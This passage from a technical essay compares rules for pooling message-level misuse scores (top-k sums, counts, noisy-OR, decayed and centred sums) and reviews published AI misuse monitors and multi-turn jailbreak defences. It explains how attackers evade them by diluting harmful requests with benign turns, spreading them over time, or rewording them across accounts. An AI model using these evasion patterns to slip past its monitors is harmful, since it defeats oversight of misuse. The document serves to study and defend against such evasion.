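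The 54 misses show the effect of the share term. Corll attributes 39 of them to conversations with matches in a single low-weight category and too few matching turns. The other 15 were attacks that built up gradually, where harmless opening turns lowered the share of matching turns. The test set contained 100 such attacks, so the formula missed 15% of them. It apparently missed none of the 300 attacks that combined several categories, which get the extra category term. Without those 300, recall on the constructed attacks would be about 81%.

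Another 60 conversations contained one turn with an attack phrase among three or four harmless turns. Corll labelled these benign, and the formula flagged none of them, because a single match at 0.5 in a four-turn conversation scores only 0.61. The label makes sense for a proxy that has a separate check for single messages. A provider looking for rare misuse might count them as attacks, in which case recall would be 534 out of 648, or 82.4%.

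The attacks were also mostly synthetic. Corll extracted 5,529 sentences from a public collection of adversarial prompts, sorted them into categories that the detector looks for and assembled them into 579 conversations. The other nine attack conversations were handwritten. The high recall is therefore weak evidence of how often the patterns would match real attacks. On two outside datasets, where attackers used innocuous language or social engineering, recall was 0% with both the weighted mean and the new formula. Corll excluded these datasets from the results as outside the scope of pattern matching. The benign conversations are more realistic, since 10,000 of them came from real ChatGPT use, although Corll kept only conversations whose turns were all marked non-toxic.

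When Corll varied the persistence factor, recall jumped from 77.4% at 0.375 to 89.8% at 0.400, catching about 73 more attacks, while the false positive rate rose only from 1.11% to 1.19%. He calls this a phase transition. It happens because two categories have a weight of 0.3. If every turn in a conversation matches one of them, the score is 0.675 with the lower factor and exactly 0.700 with the higher one, so all such conversations cross the threshold together. Recall would probably change more smoothly with a classifier whose scores vary continuously.

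Because of this jump, it matters whether Corll chose the factor on separate data. He says he tuned the settings on a validation set and reported final results on a 20% holdout, data kept aside for a single final test, but the numbers don't fit this description. The datasets he lists contain 9, 579, 6, 60 and 10,000 conversations, which add up to exactly 10,654. His graph of the tuning results shows the same totals of 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, and at a factor of 0.45 the tuning results match the final ones. The test set also includes the nine handwritten attacks he had used to show how the weighted mean fails.

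The 10,654 conversations are therefore very probably the whole corpus, used for both tuning and testing. Ordinary overfitting may be small, since there were only five settings to tune on so many conversations. But moving one setting from 0.375 to 0.400 added 12 points of recall, and nobody has shown that this gain would carry over to new attacks.

Promptfoo, which publishes a catalogue of weaknesses in AI applications, nevertheless advises developers to replace weighted averaging with Corll's formula. A better test would add harmless messages to known attacks and measure how recall changes. Pramod and colleagues built suitable data from 582 harmful agent transcripts. Between each pair of consecutive harmful requests, they inserted a benign one with a probability of one half. The typical attack had seven harmful requests and gained about three benign ones, so about 70% of the user's requests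 were still harmful. This is very mild dilution compared with an account where three messages in a thousand are harmful.

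## Top-k sums and counts above a threshold

An average uses every message, including the hundreds unrelated to the misuse, while the maximum uses only one. A provider can instead judge an account by a handful of its most suspicious messages.

### Three rules applied to one list

Write s_(1) for an account's highest message score, s_(2) for its second-highest, and so on. The top-k sum is

s_(1) + s_(2) + … + s_(k),

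and the top-k mean is this sum divided by k. If k is the same for every account, both put accounts in the same order, so a threshold of 2.1 on the top-3 sum has the same effect as 0.7 on the top-3 mean. With k = 1, both are the maximum. For accounts with fewer than k messages, the provider should still divide by k. Otherwise a single high score from a new user is enough to flag the account.

A top-fraction rule keeps a fixed share of the messages, say the highest-scoring 20%, and averages their scores. For n messages, k is 0.2 × n, rounded up, so it grows with the history.

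A count rule flags the account if at least m messages score at or above the message threshold τ. This is the same as checking whether the m-th highest score reaches τ. A percentile works similarly, except that m grows with n.

An example account has ten messages that score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02, and the first three are harmful. The top-3 sum is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3. The top 20% is two messages, with a mean score of 0.85. With τ at 0.5, the count is 3. The table shows what happens to these values as the user sends more benign messages that score 0.02. The innocent account in the last row has the same benign scores and no harmful messages.

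| Account | Top-3 sum | Mean of top 20% | Messages at or above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 messages, 3 harmful | 2.3 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 100 messages, 3 harmful | 2.3 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 1,000 messages, 3 harmful | 2.3 | 0.033 | 3 |
| 1,000 messages, none harmful | 0.5 | 0.022 | 0 |

The top-3 sum and the count don't change, because the new messages never displace the harmful ones. The top-fraction score falls sharply, because at 1,000 messages it averages 200 scores, 197 of them benign.

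A fixed fraction therefore delays dilution without preventing it. With the threshold of 0.1 from the earlier example, a plain mean catches the misuser in histories of up to 33 messages, and the mean of the top 20% catches them in histories of up to 165. In return, the number of messages an innocent user sends has little effect on their score. If benign scores follow a normal distribution, the mean of the top 20% stays about 1.4 standard deviations above the benign mean as a long history grows.

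Averaging a fixed fraction of the highest scores suits problems where longer histories contain more of what the monitor is meant to detect. Ji (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Local-to-Global Anomaly Learning for Longitudinal Medication Trajectories*, scores each of a patient's visits for unusual prescriptions and averages the top 20%. On records with artificial anomalies, this gave an average precision (a measure of how well the score ranks altered histories above originals) of 0.784, compared with 0.778 for the maximum and 0.773 for the mean. The difference from the maximum was within statistical uncertainty. The maximum did better than the top-20% average when the anomaly was a single changed drug, but worse when it covered several visits. Raising the fraction to 30% lowered average precision to 0.766.

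### Protection against a single error

If the classifier wrongly gives 0.95 to one message in the innocent account above, the account's maximum jumps from 0.3 to 0.95, higher than the misuser's 0.9. The innocent account's top-3 sum rises only to 0.95 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.35, well below the misuser's 2.3, and its count above the threshold is 1.

This works because no message can add more than 1 to the sum, so two scores of 1 cannot reach a threshold of 2.1. If a provider adds up raw classifier outputs that have no upper limit, as Ji does, one extreme value can still push the sum over the threshold.

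For the count rule, the protection is easy to calculate. If a is the message-level false positive rate and errors are independent, an innocent account with n messages has n × a false alarms on average. When this number is small, the chance of at least m false alarms is approximately

(n × a)^m / m!.

The next table gives exact values for a = 0.001.

| Messages | At least 1 false alarm | At least 2 | At least 3 |
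|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.004% | under 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 0.015% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% | 8.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |

With m = 3, the provider flags very few innocent users who have sent 100 messages, but this false-positive rate climbs steeply as users send more. While the rate is small, doubling the number of messages doubles it for m = 1 and multiplies it by eight for m = 3. At 10,000 messages, requiring three flags instead of one makes almost no difference, so the provider has to raise m for busy accounts or count only flags from a fixed period.

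Alternatively, it can keep m at 3 and make the message threshold stricter. Flagging 1% of innocent accounts with 1,000 messages then requires a message-level false positive rate of about 0.0004. That is about 40 times the rate the maximum rule allows, so the threshold can be lower than under that rule and catch weaker signs of misuse.

A higher m also lowers recall. If the classifier catches each harmful message with a probability of 0.8, independently, and a misuser sends three, the provider flags 99% of such misusers with m = 1, 90% with m = 2 and only 51% with m = 3. For misusers who send ten harmful messages, recall with m = 3 is above 99.9%. The choice of m therefore depends mostly on how little misuse the provider wants to act on. A top-k sum, unlike a count, can include scores just below the threshold. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give a top-3 sum of 2.2, but a count with τ = 0.5 includes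 only the first two.

Sportradar, a sports data company, publishes a count-based formula that scores each user from 0 to 100 for signs of risk in their messages. A message counts as flagged if a model gives it a probability of at least 0.60. In the seven-day version, one flagged message gives 5 points, three give 15, and eight or more give 30. The share of messages that are flagged adds up to 20 more, but only if at least three messages are flagged, so one false alarm among five messages adds nothing for share. The remaining points depend on the model's confidence, how many separate days had flags, whether flags increased from the previous week, and how many fell on one day.

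Sportradar also adjusts the counts to the period. A user needs 8 flagged messages in a week, or 80 in a year, to earn the full 30 points. A single strong signal triggers a separate alert, so an operator can respond to urgent cases before the count builds up. AI providers could likewise use one rule for very high scores and another for repeated moderate ones.

### Why busy accounts still score higher

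A benign message can enter the top k and raise the top-k sum, but can never lower it. If benign scores are independent and have the same distribution, message n + 1 has a k/(n + 1) chance of being among the k highest so far. For k = 3, that is 27% for the eleventh message and 0.3% for the 1,001st. The sum therefore keeps rising with use, but more and more slowly.

If benign scores are normally distributed, the mean of an innocent user's top three scores is on average about 1.1 standard deviations above the benign mean after 10 messages, 2.2 after 100, 3.0 after 1,000 and 3.6 after 10,000. A sum of all scores rises far more, but a fixed threshold on the top-3 sum will still flag heavy users more often than light ones. As with the maximum, the provider should set separate thresholds for different volumes of traffic.

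A large k makes a top-k sum worse at detecting rare misuse. If a misuser sends three harmful messages and k is 10, the other seven places go to the highest benign scores, which add noise to the sum but no evidence of misuse.

Tian, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Robust Temporal Feature Magnitude Learning*, offer some theory for choosing k. They compare the top-k means of normal videos and videos with a fixed number of abnormal clips. The expected difference doesn't fall as k rises to the number of abnormal clips, but it approaches zero when k becomes very large. Their proof relies on an assumed probability that a selected clip is abnormal, which for μ abnormal clips is

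min(μ, k) / (k + ε),

where ε is a small positive number. With μ = 3 and ε = 0.4, the probability is 71% for k = 1, 88% for k = 3, 68% for k = 4 and 29% for k = 10. The early increase comes from the assumption that the highest-scoring clip is sometimes a false alarm, so it is not evidence that a real classifier behaves this way. The later decline is ordinary dilution. For a provider, the result supports setting k close to the smallest number of harmful messages that it wants to detect.

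But this number differs between misusers. Sapkota and Yu (2022) make the same objection for videos in *Bayesian Nonparametric Submodular Video Partition for Robust Anomaly Detection*, and report that detection on two surveillance datasets fluctuated strongly with k. Both they and Tian and colleagues use the top k while training a classifier, where a poor choice of k also affects what the classifier learns. The choice may matter less for a provider that only combines finished scores.

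### Near-duplicates

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but people often resend nearly the same text. For example, someone might paste the same instructions above each new document. If the classifier wrongly scores those instructions 0.9, three copies produce a top-3 sum of 2.7, which is higher than the misuser's 2.3. The same error then fills all three places, so a k of 3 offers no more protection than the maximum.

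If the message-level false positive rate is 0.001, a count rule with m = 3 has an 8% chance of flagging an innocent account with 1,000 different messages. If the account instead has 250 different messages, each sent four times, the chance rises to 22%, because a single error is counted four times and is enough to flag the account. If the provider removes the copies before counting, the chance falls to 0.2%.

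Repetition on this scale is common in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations. In a larger edition of the collection, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) discarded about three-quarters of the English conversations with a filter for repeated queries. These figures include repetition across users, which doesn't affect an individual account's score. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) looked for repetition within single users, identified by IP address, and classified 5,777 of them (about 6%) as scripted because the same stretch of text kept appearing in their messages. Such users probably also send more messages than most.

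Sportradar's formula doesn't remove duplicates. An innocent user might send 40 messages in a week, including ten copies of the same message on one day, and the model might wrongly score each copy at 0.8. If the user had no flags the week before, the formula gives them 80 points out of 100, which Sportradar labels "high priority".

The simplest remedy is to compute a hash of each message, a short code derived from its text, and keep only one message per hash. This removes exact copies but not edited templates, because changing a single character completely changes an ordinary hash. The provider can find edited templates by comparing overlapping stretches of text, as *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* does. In video, the k highest-scoring segments often come from the same few seconds, so Sapkota and Yu group similar segments into scenes and select a varied set. A provider could similarly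 take the highest score from each conversation and add up the k highest of those, although several distinct harmful requests in one conversation would then count only once.

Removing duplicates can also discard real evidence, because a user who tries the same harmful request twenty times is more worrying than one who tries it once. Splunk's *Removing redundant alerts with the dedup command* describes how to count each event only once towards a risk score. Splunk's *Limit Risk Rule Score Stacking* describes a softer option, which caps the contribution of any one source of alerts at three times its highest score. Fifty alerts worth 20 points each from one source then add 60 points instead of 1,000. A provider could apply the same cap to each group of near-identical messages, so that repetition raises the total but can't dominate it.

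### A monitor that combines these rules

Brown and colleagues combine a top-k sum, a minimum count and deduplication in a monitor for cyberattacks split across many accounts. The monitor groups requests by content instead of by account, because the requests in one attack come from different accounts.

1. A language model reads the request with the conversation so far and scores it from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
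2. The monitor turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the centres of existing clusters of similar requests from all users. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
3. It adds the request to the cluster's buffer, which it sorts by score and deduplicates by hash.
4. It orders a further review if the request's own score is high, though not high enough for outright refusal. It also does so if the cluster's k highest scores add up to more than a threshold and at least k earlier entries exceed a minimum score.
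5. A language model reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it. Its instructions treat the scores as hints and give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

The two conditions on the cluster exclude different cases. With k = 3, a sum threshold of 1.8 and a minimum score of 0.5 as illustrative values, scores of 1.0, 0.45 and 0.4 pass the sum but fail the count, because one message supplies most of the total and the other two fall below the minimum. Three scores of 0.55 pass the count but fail the sum. Scores of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 pass both.

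A false alarm at this stage does much less harm than wrongly closing an account, because the top-k sum only triggers a closer reading. About 99% of requests have almost no extra delay. A provider can therefore use a more sensitive threshold than it could if the sum led directly to enforcement. The final reading resembles an earlier design in *Magnet* (2026), in which a language model judges the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's history.

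Brown and colleagues added deduplication after six people had spent two months attacking earlier versions with full access to the monitor's scores and clusters. Ambiguous requests had stayed in the buffers too long and caused many false positives. The attackers could also scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters by rewording them, so the final version consults several related clusters. People who tried to talk the model out of its restrictions reused variants of the same attempt across accounts, and the monitor unexpectedly flagged them more often as the variants accumulated. Hash deduplication keeps these variants if their wording differs.

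### Results with 10 and 100 times as much benign traffic

In the main test, Brown and colleagues hid split-up attacks among benign conversations from coding agents and web chats, with either 10 or 100 benign conversations for each harmful one. They compared the full system with a standard monitor that used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but saw only one conversation at a time. Recall here is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false positive rate is the share of benign conversations in which it refused anything.

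| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |

The ranges cover several threshold settings. At another setting, the cluster monitor reached 85.0% recall with the heavier background at a false positive rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for the standard monitor at the same recall. With the lighter background, the cluster monitor had reached similar recall at a false positive rate of about 3% or less. Noise accumulation would produce this increase, since the heavier background has ten times as many benign requests that could take up places in the buffers, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

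The same setting also detected attacks earlier. On the paper's measure of slow detections, it took 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor with 68.3% recall. Some of that gain comes from the setting's higher recall, because the measure counts a missed attack as detected at the attack's last step.

These false positive rates are too high for automatic action against accounts. At 1.47%, the monitor would refuse something in about 400 of 27,200 benign conversations, the number in one of the test streams. The rate is per conversation, so if errors were independent, 77% of innocent users with 100 conversations each would have at least one refusal.

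The results are also weak evidence about the top-k rule, because the full system differs from the standard monitor in its clusters, deduplicated buffers, trigger and second reading by a language model, and any of these could account for the improvement. Brown and colleagues report no ablation, a test that removes or replaces one component at a time. A version that ordered a review whenever a cluster's single highest score crossed a threshold might do as well, but nobody has published that comparison for this monitor.

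## Running sums with exponential decay

A top-k sum ignores most of an account's messages, so it can miss misuse that consists of many weak signals. A running sum uses every score, but in its plain form it gave the heavy innocent user in the first example a score of 20 and a misuser with 100 messages only 4.64. This problem comes more from the numbers the provider adds than from the addition.

### When adding is the right rule

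Suppose that all message scores are independent, and that a message gets score s with known probability f_0(s) if it comes from an innocent user and f_1(s) if it comes from a misuser. The likelihood ratio is f_1(s)/f_0(s). A ratio of 9 means that a misuser's message is nine times as likely as an innocent user's to get that score.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the account belongs to a misuser are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each message. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

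log odds after n messages = log prior odds + ln(f_1(s_1)/f_0(s_1)) + … + ln(f_1(s_n)/f_0(s_n)).

Under these assumptions, a threshold on the sum of log-likelihood ratios has the highest recall of any rule with the same false positive rate, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

Adding raw probabilities differs from adding log-likelihood ratios. If a provider calibrates its classifier on data that are half harmful and half benign, a score of p corresponds to a log-likelihood ratio of ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds.

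| Message score | Added to a sum of raw scores | Added to a sum of log-likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 6.91 |

A message scored 0.02 is evidence against misuse, but it still raises the raw sum. Two messages scored 0.5 provide no evidence either way, yet they add more to the sum than one message scored 0.999. A score of 0.9 also adds nearly as much as a score of 0.999, although the odds of misuse are 9 to 1 for the first and 999 to 1 for the second.

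Summing log-likelihood ratios can overstate the evidence. An overconfident classifier that wrongly returns a score of 0.999999 adds 13.8 to the sum in one step. Adding the ratios also assumes that messages are independent, so near-identical messages count the same evidence repeatedly.

The assumption that all of a misuser's messages are harmful is a bigger problem for account monitoring. If an account has three messages scored 0.999 and 97 scored 0.02, its log-likelihood ratios add up to about −357. This is overwhelming evidence against the hypothesis that every message is harmful, so the provider would dismiss the account despite the three high scores.

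The provider can instead assume that only a share ε of a misuser's messages are harmful. A message with likelihood ratio L then adds ln(1 − ε + εL). If ε is 0.03, a score of 0.02 subtracts only 0.03 and a score of 0.999 adds 3.4, so the same account totals about +7.4. However, the provider has to guess ε, and the true share varies between misusers.

### Noisy-OR

Another common way to pool probabilities is the noisy-OR rule:

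1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n).

If the probabilities are calibrated and independent, this is the chance that at least one message is harmful. No message can lower the result, although the rule looks safer than a sum because the result stays between 0 and 1. If every benign message scores 0.02, an innocent account reaches 18% after 10 messages, 87% after 100 and over 99.9999% after 1,000. A misuser with three messages at 0.9 and seven at 0.02 gets 99.91%, and an innocent user passes that after about 350 messages.

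The arithmetic would be right if 2% of those messages were harmful, but 0.02 may just be the score the classifier gives to homework and recipes. Noisy-OR also ranks accounts in the same order as the sum of −ln(1 − p_i), which is close to the plain sum when the scores are small.

Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) describe this drift in scores for AI agents in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*. They measure whether editing a skill file, which tells an agent how to do a certain task, makes the agent more inclined to seek sensitive data. In an appendix, they suggest adding up the scores of a skill's edits, converting the total into a probability of a violation, and combining the probabilities for all of an agent's skills with noisy-OR. They point out that the combined probability can approach 1 as skills accumulate, even when each skill's risk is low. For example, fifty skills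 with a 5% risk each give a combined probability of 92%.

Their remedy takes account of usage. If the agent has used skill i n_i times over some period, and all its m skills N times in total, the risk becomes

1 − ((1 − p_1)^(n_1) × … × (1 − p_m)^(n_m))^(1/N).

With the correction, fifty skills with a 5% risk each give a combined score of 5%. But the Nth root turns the hidden sum into an average, so many low-risk uses can again dilute a high-risk one. If an agent uses a skill with a 90% risk once and skills with a 2% risk 99 times, its score is 4.2%, compared with 2% for an agent that uses only the 2% skills. The original formula estimates the chance that at least one skill causes a violation, while the corrected one is closer to a typical risk per use. Leshin and colleagues call both formulas heuristics and report no test of either.

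*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested several ways of pooling signals on simulated security logs, with 26 types of attack hidden among about 415,000 events a day. Detection rules turned suspicious events into signals, and the system combined the signals about each person, device or service. With a limit of ten false positives a day, summing the signals found 2% of the attacks and noisy-OR found 10%.

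Recall rose to 49% when Canale sharply discounted signals from rules that fire often. A signal with score s was weighted s/(1 + f/10), where f is the number of times its rule fires per day, so a signal from a rule that fired 90 times a day kept a tenth of its score. Attacks are rare, so f mostly measures how often benign activity sets off the rule, and the discount roughly substitutes for the denominator of a likelihood ratio. Canale describes the positive results as best cases because the simulation has complete logs and perfect links between accounts and devices.

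### Adding decay

A decayed sum reduces the old total before adding each new score:

S_t = g × S_(t−1) + s_t.

The decay factor g lies between 0 and 1. Expanding the formula gives s_t + g s_(t−1) + g² s_(t−2) + …, so a score from k steps ago has weight g^k. The half-life, the number of steps it takes for a score's weight to halve, is ln(0.5)/ln(g), which is 6.6 steps for g = 0.9, 13.5 for 0.95 and 69 for 0.99. The provider needs to store only the latest total.

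An innocent user's sum stops rising when decay removes as much at each step as a new message adds. If benign scores average μ, this happens when S = gS + μ, which gives a steady level of

μ/(1 − g).

If benign messages score 0.02 on average and the decay factor g is 0.99, an innocent user's running sum rises from 0 to about 1.3 after 100 messages and eventually settles at an average of 2.0, as much as two certain detections would add. With a threshold of 2.5, an established innocent user is on average only 0.5 below the threshold, while a new user is 2.5 below it.

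The same reasoning gives the noise. If benign scores are independent with variance σ², the variance V of the sum settles where V = g²V + σ², so

V = σ²/(1 − g²).

If each message's score has a standard deviation of 0.1 and g = 0.99, the decayed sum has a standard deviation of 0.71, however long the account has existed. The plain sum's standard deviation is 3.2 after 1,000 messages and keeps growing. Decay limits noise, but only by discounting old evidence, so a score of 0.9 contributes just 0.12 after 200 more messages.

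A decayed sum can cross a threshold that no single message reaches, which Corll proved a weighted average cannot do. The sum still has an upper limit, though a higher one than the average has. With g = 0.9, a run of messages that each score 0.5 brings the sum close to 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If θ is 6, the provider never flags the run, however long it lasts.

A longer half-life keeps more evidence in the running sum, but also more noise. In Canale's simulation, raising the half-life from 1 to 24 hours increased false positives from 9.7 to 120 a day, and Canale concludes that risk should be short-lived. But the main simulations covered only 36 to 48 hours, so they are weak evidence about misuse spread over weeks.

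### Centring, floors and caps

Centring subtracts the average benign score from each new score:

S_t = g × S_(t−1) + (s_t − μ).

An innocent user's expected score is now zero at every message, so one threshold works more equally well for new and established accounts. The noise is unchanged, with a standard deviation of 0.71 in the example. Centring works only for users whose harmless messages score close to the average. A security researcher whose harmless messages average 0.05 still settles at (0.05 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.99) = 3. The provider could subtract each user's own average instead, but then steady misuse would become part of the baseline and stop raising the score.

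*FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that handle financial transactions. The monitor adds up the risk scores of an agent's last five steps and calls a stronger language model as judge if the total exceeds 1. Five steps scoring 0.22 each total 1.1, so the rule can detect a pattern that no single step reveals. But the scores aren't centred. Each action starts with a fixed risk from 0.10 to 0.80, depending on what it can change, so two ordinary actions at 0.55 are enough to cross the threshold.

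In their tests, the rule sent 20.3% of the steps in benign cases to the stronger judge and 19.8% of those in attacks. The sum did not help distinguish attacks from routine work, though attack cases had fewer steps, which left less time for risk to build up. Jia and colleagues use the sum only to decide which judge checks a step, but a poor choice still lets attacks through. When they sent every step to the stronger judge, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 15.0% to 8.4%.

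Centring creates a new problem, because messages that score below average now earn credit. With g = 0.99, a long run of messages at 0 brings the sum down to −2, and a later message at 0.9 still leaves it well below zero. A floor removes the credit:

S_t = max(0, g × S_(t−1) + s_t − μ).

The floor also raises an innocent user's average score above zero, because it cuts off random movements below zero and keeps those above. Without decay, noise therefore accumulates again, even though every message's score is centred. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per message, the average rises to about 2.5 after 1,000 messages and 8 after 10,000. With g = 0.99, it stops at about 0.6. A provider that wants no decay can limit the rise by subtracting somewhat more than the benign mean from each message's score. Log-likelihood ratios already include this margin, because their average over benign messages is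 negative.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a running total to detect conversations that gradually lead a model past its safety training. For each turn, it computes a risk score from a language model's internal activations, converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the benign average and adds the result to the total, which can't fall below zero. This is a form of CUSUM, a sequential test that raises an alarm once the total crosses a threshold.

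Removing the running total raised the false positive rate from 7.9% to 13.8% and recall from 88.7% to 93.8%, so the running total may only have made the detector flag fewer conversations. A comparison at equal false positive rates would show whether the running total helps separate attacks from benign conversations. The test conversations averaged around five turns, so upward drift at the floor had little time to build up.

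A cap on each message's contribution limits the effect of a single wrong score, although Yan and colleagues set theirs so high that one message can still add as much as six messages scored 0.9. A cap on the total limits how long an alarm lasts. If a user sends 100 messages scored 0.9 and then only benign ones, the sum with centring and g = 0.99 rises to about 56 and takes some 290 benign messages to fall below a threshold of 3. With the total capped at 5, it takes about 50. Capping the total makes sense if a high total slows a user down or triggers extra checks, but a reviewer who has to rank the worst accounts should see the uncapped total.

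The security company CrowdStrike uses a more gradual cap to detect abuse of its own products. As Drew, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning*, explain, the company's analysts sort risk factors into tiers by severity. If t factors in a tier apply to an event, the tier contributes

W × (1 − e^(−αt)),

where W is the tier's weight and α sets how quickly the contribution levels off. With α at 0.5, one factor earns 39% of W, two earn 63% and three earn 78%. Reassuring factors subtract from the total, which the system then limits to between 0 and 1.

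Drew and colleagues call this exponential decay, but the decay depends on the number of factors, not their age. The formula is the noisy-OR of t equal risks, multiplied by W. The contribution therefore approaches W instead of 1, so many minor factors together can't exceed their tier's cap. The company reports 35% more coverage of known abuse and 30% fewer alerts than with its earlier rules, but these gains come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the cap helped.

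### A message clock or a time clock

A provider can apply the decay factor once per message or once per hour, day or month. If it applies the factor per message, each benign message reduces the weight of earlier harmful ones. Suppose a user sends five harmful messages, each scoring 3 standard deviations above the benign average. The table shows how far the sum is above its normal level just after the fifth, in standard deviations of an established innocent user's sum.

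| Decay factor per message | Half-life in messages | Five harmful messages in a row | One harmful message in every 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (latest message only) | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

At g = 0.95, the burst stands out clearly, but the same five messages are hard to distinguish from noise when they are 20 messages apart. A longer half-life doesn't help, because the noise from the messages in between also lasts longer. When the harmful messages are spread out like this, they stand out less in all three sums than in the latest message's score alone.

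Jia and colleagues partly turn off per-message decay for this reason. Alongside the five-step sum, their monitor scores the user's requests with a decaying maximum, which is the higher of the current turn's risk and 0.7 times the previous score. A weak signal at 0.30 falls to 0.21 after one harmless turn, below the 0.25 at which the monitor warns the agent. But after any of three strong signs, such as an appeal to an approval that doesn't exist, the factor becomes 1 for the rest of the session, so harmless turns no longer lower the score. The drawback is that a false alarm on one of these signs also lasts for the rest of the session.

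A less drastic option is to make the decay depend on the user's behaviour. *MiniRep* (2026), a method for combining the answers of AI agents that debate each other, keeps a record of each agent's suspicious behaviour. It ties part of the record's decay to repeated proposals that meet its conditions on quality and risk, and a response with no usable answer doesn't erase a recorded risk. A provider could similarly stop empty or trivial messages from counting as decay steps, though ordinary benign requests would still erase evidence of misuse.

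If the total decays with time rather than with each message, heavy users build up higher totals because they add more between decay steps. Suppose the provider multiplies the total by 0.9 each day and adds that day's scores. If benign messages average 0.02, someone who sends 1,000 a day adds 20 a day and settles at 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, while someone who sends 10 a day settles at 2. The light user would need about 200 messages scored 1 in a single day to match the heavy user's ordinary total.

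Centring brings both users' average totals to zero, but the heavy user's total is still noisier. With a standard deviation of 0.1 per message, the centred total has a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the light user and 7 for the heavy user. Three harmful messages at 0.9 on one day raise the total by 2.64, which is 3.6 standard deviations for the light user and under 0.4 for the heavy user. As with the plain sum, a threshold that rises with volume protects heavy users from false flags but doesn't restore the lost recall.

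Palo Alto Networks' *User Risk Scoring* describes a deployed product whose risk scores decay with elapsed time. Each employee of a customer company gets a score from 5 to 100, based on breaches of the company's policies. An incident's influence halves about every 30 days, and the score returns to 5 if nothing new happens. An administrator can also reset it by hand. The documentation describes incidents more than 60 days old as contributing very little, but with this half-life an incident still has about a quarter of its original influence on day 60.

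The product counts incidents rather than raw activity, so ordinary behaviour adds nothing unless it causes a false alarm. This has much of the same effect as centring. But false alarms still grow with activity. With a 30-day half-life and equal weights, someone with one false incident a day would build up the equivalent of about 44 fresh incidents before any cap, while someone with one every 100 days would average 0.4.

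Such false alarms often share a cause. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) notes that a harmless misconfiguration can produce many alerts, but usually from one or very few detection rules, whereas a multi-step attack is more likely to trigger different rules. One of its proposed scores therefore rises with the number of different alerts for a user or machine within a time window. An AI provider could use the same idea to stop one recurring classifier error from keeping an account's score high indefinitely.

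For a single agent run, a message clock usually works better, since an agent may take a hundred steps in a minute or wait hours for a reply. For accounts, a time clock prevents users from clearing their score by sending more messages. It also lets an old false alarm fade while an account is idle, whereas with a message clock, someone who returns after a year still has the score they left with.

### THRD's running score

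Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, propose a defence against attacks that develop over several turns of a conversation. A language model rates the current message from 1 to 5. Call this rating R. The system also makes two yes-or-no judgements at each turn: whether the conversation so far shows malicious intent, and whether the model's reply might help someone cause harm. The score for the current turn is

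F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × H,

where H combines the two judgements from the previous turn and is zero if both were favourable. The system adds a fixed penalty if F hasn't fallen over the last three turns. It answers normally up to a score of 2, answers with safety constraints up to 3.5 and refuses above that.

Suppose H is 2 after an unfavourable judgement. A message rated 1 then scores 3, one rated 3 scores 4, and one rated 5 scores 5. The history raises the score most when the current message looks harmless, and not at all when the message already has the top rating. A message rated 3 gets a constrained answer in a conversation with a clean history, but a refusal when H is 2.

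The previous total doesn't carry over into the next one, so this isn't a true decayed sum. If both judgements become favourable, their earlier effect disappears after one turn. The system takes older messages into account by rereading the conversation at every turn, which took an average of 9.6 seconds with one model and 17.2 with another. But once the system refuses a message, it refuses everything that follows in that conversation, like a running score with no decay.

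In one set of tests on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, THRD reduced the success rate of attacks from 86.7% to 1.59%. Without its judgement of the conversation's history, the rate was 26.07%, and without permanent refusal it was 5.15%. The judgement of the history evidently mattered much more than the exact formula used to weight it. Ma and colleagues tried seven versions of the formula against another attack, including one that gave the history a constant weight, and fewer than 2% of attacks succeeded with any of them.

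The tests provide little evidence about long histories. THRD's first refusal came by the second turn in 74% of attacks on one model and 91% on the other. The researchers measured unnecessary refusals with single harmless prompts that sound dangerous. THRD refused 12.4% of these on one model and 18.8% on the other, in both cases 2.8 percentage points more than without the defence. A single prompt has no history, so this test does not measure the effects of the carried-over judgements, the trend penalty or the permanent refusal.

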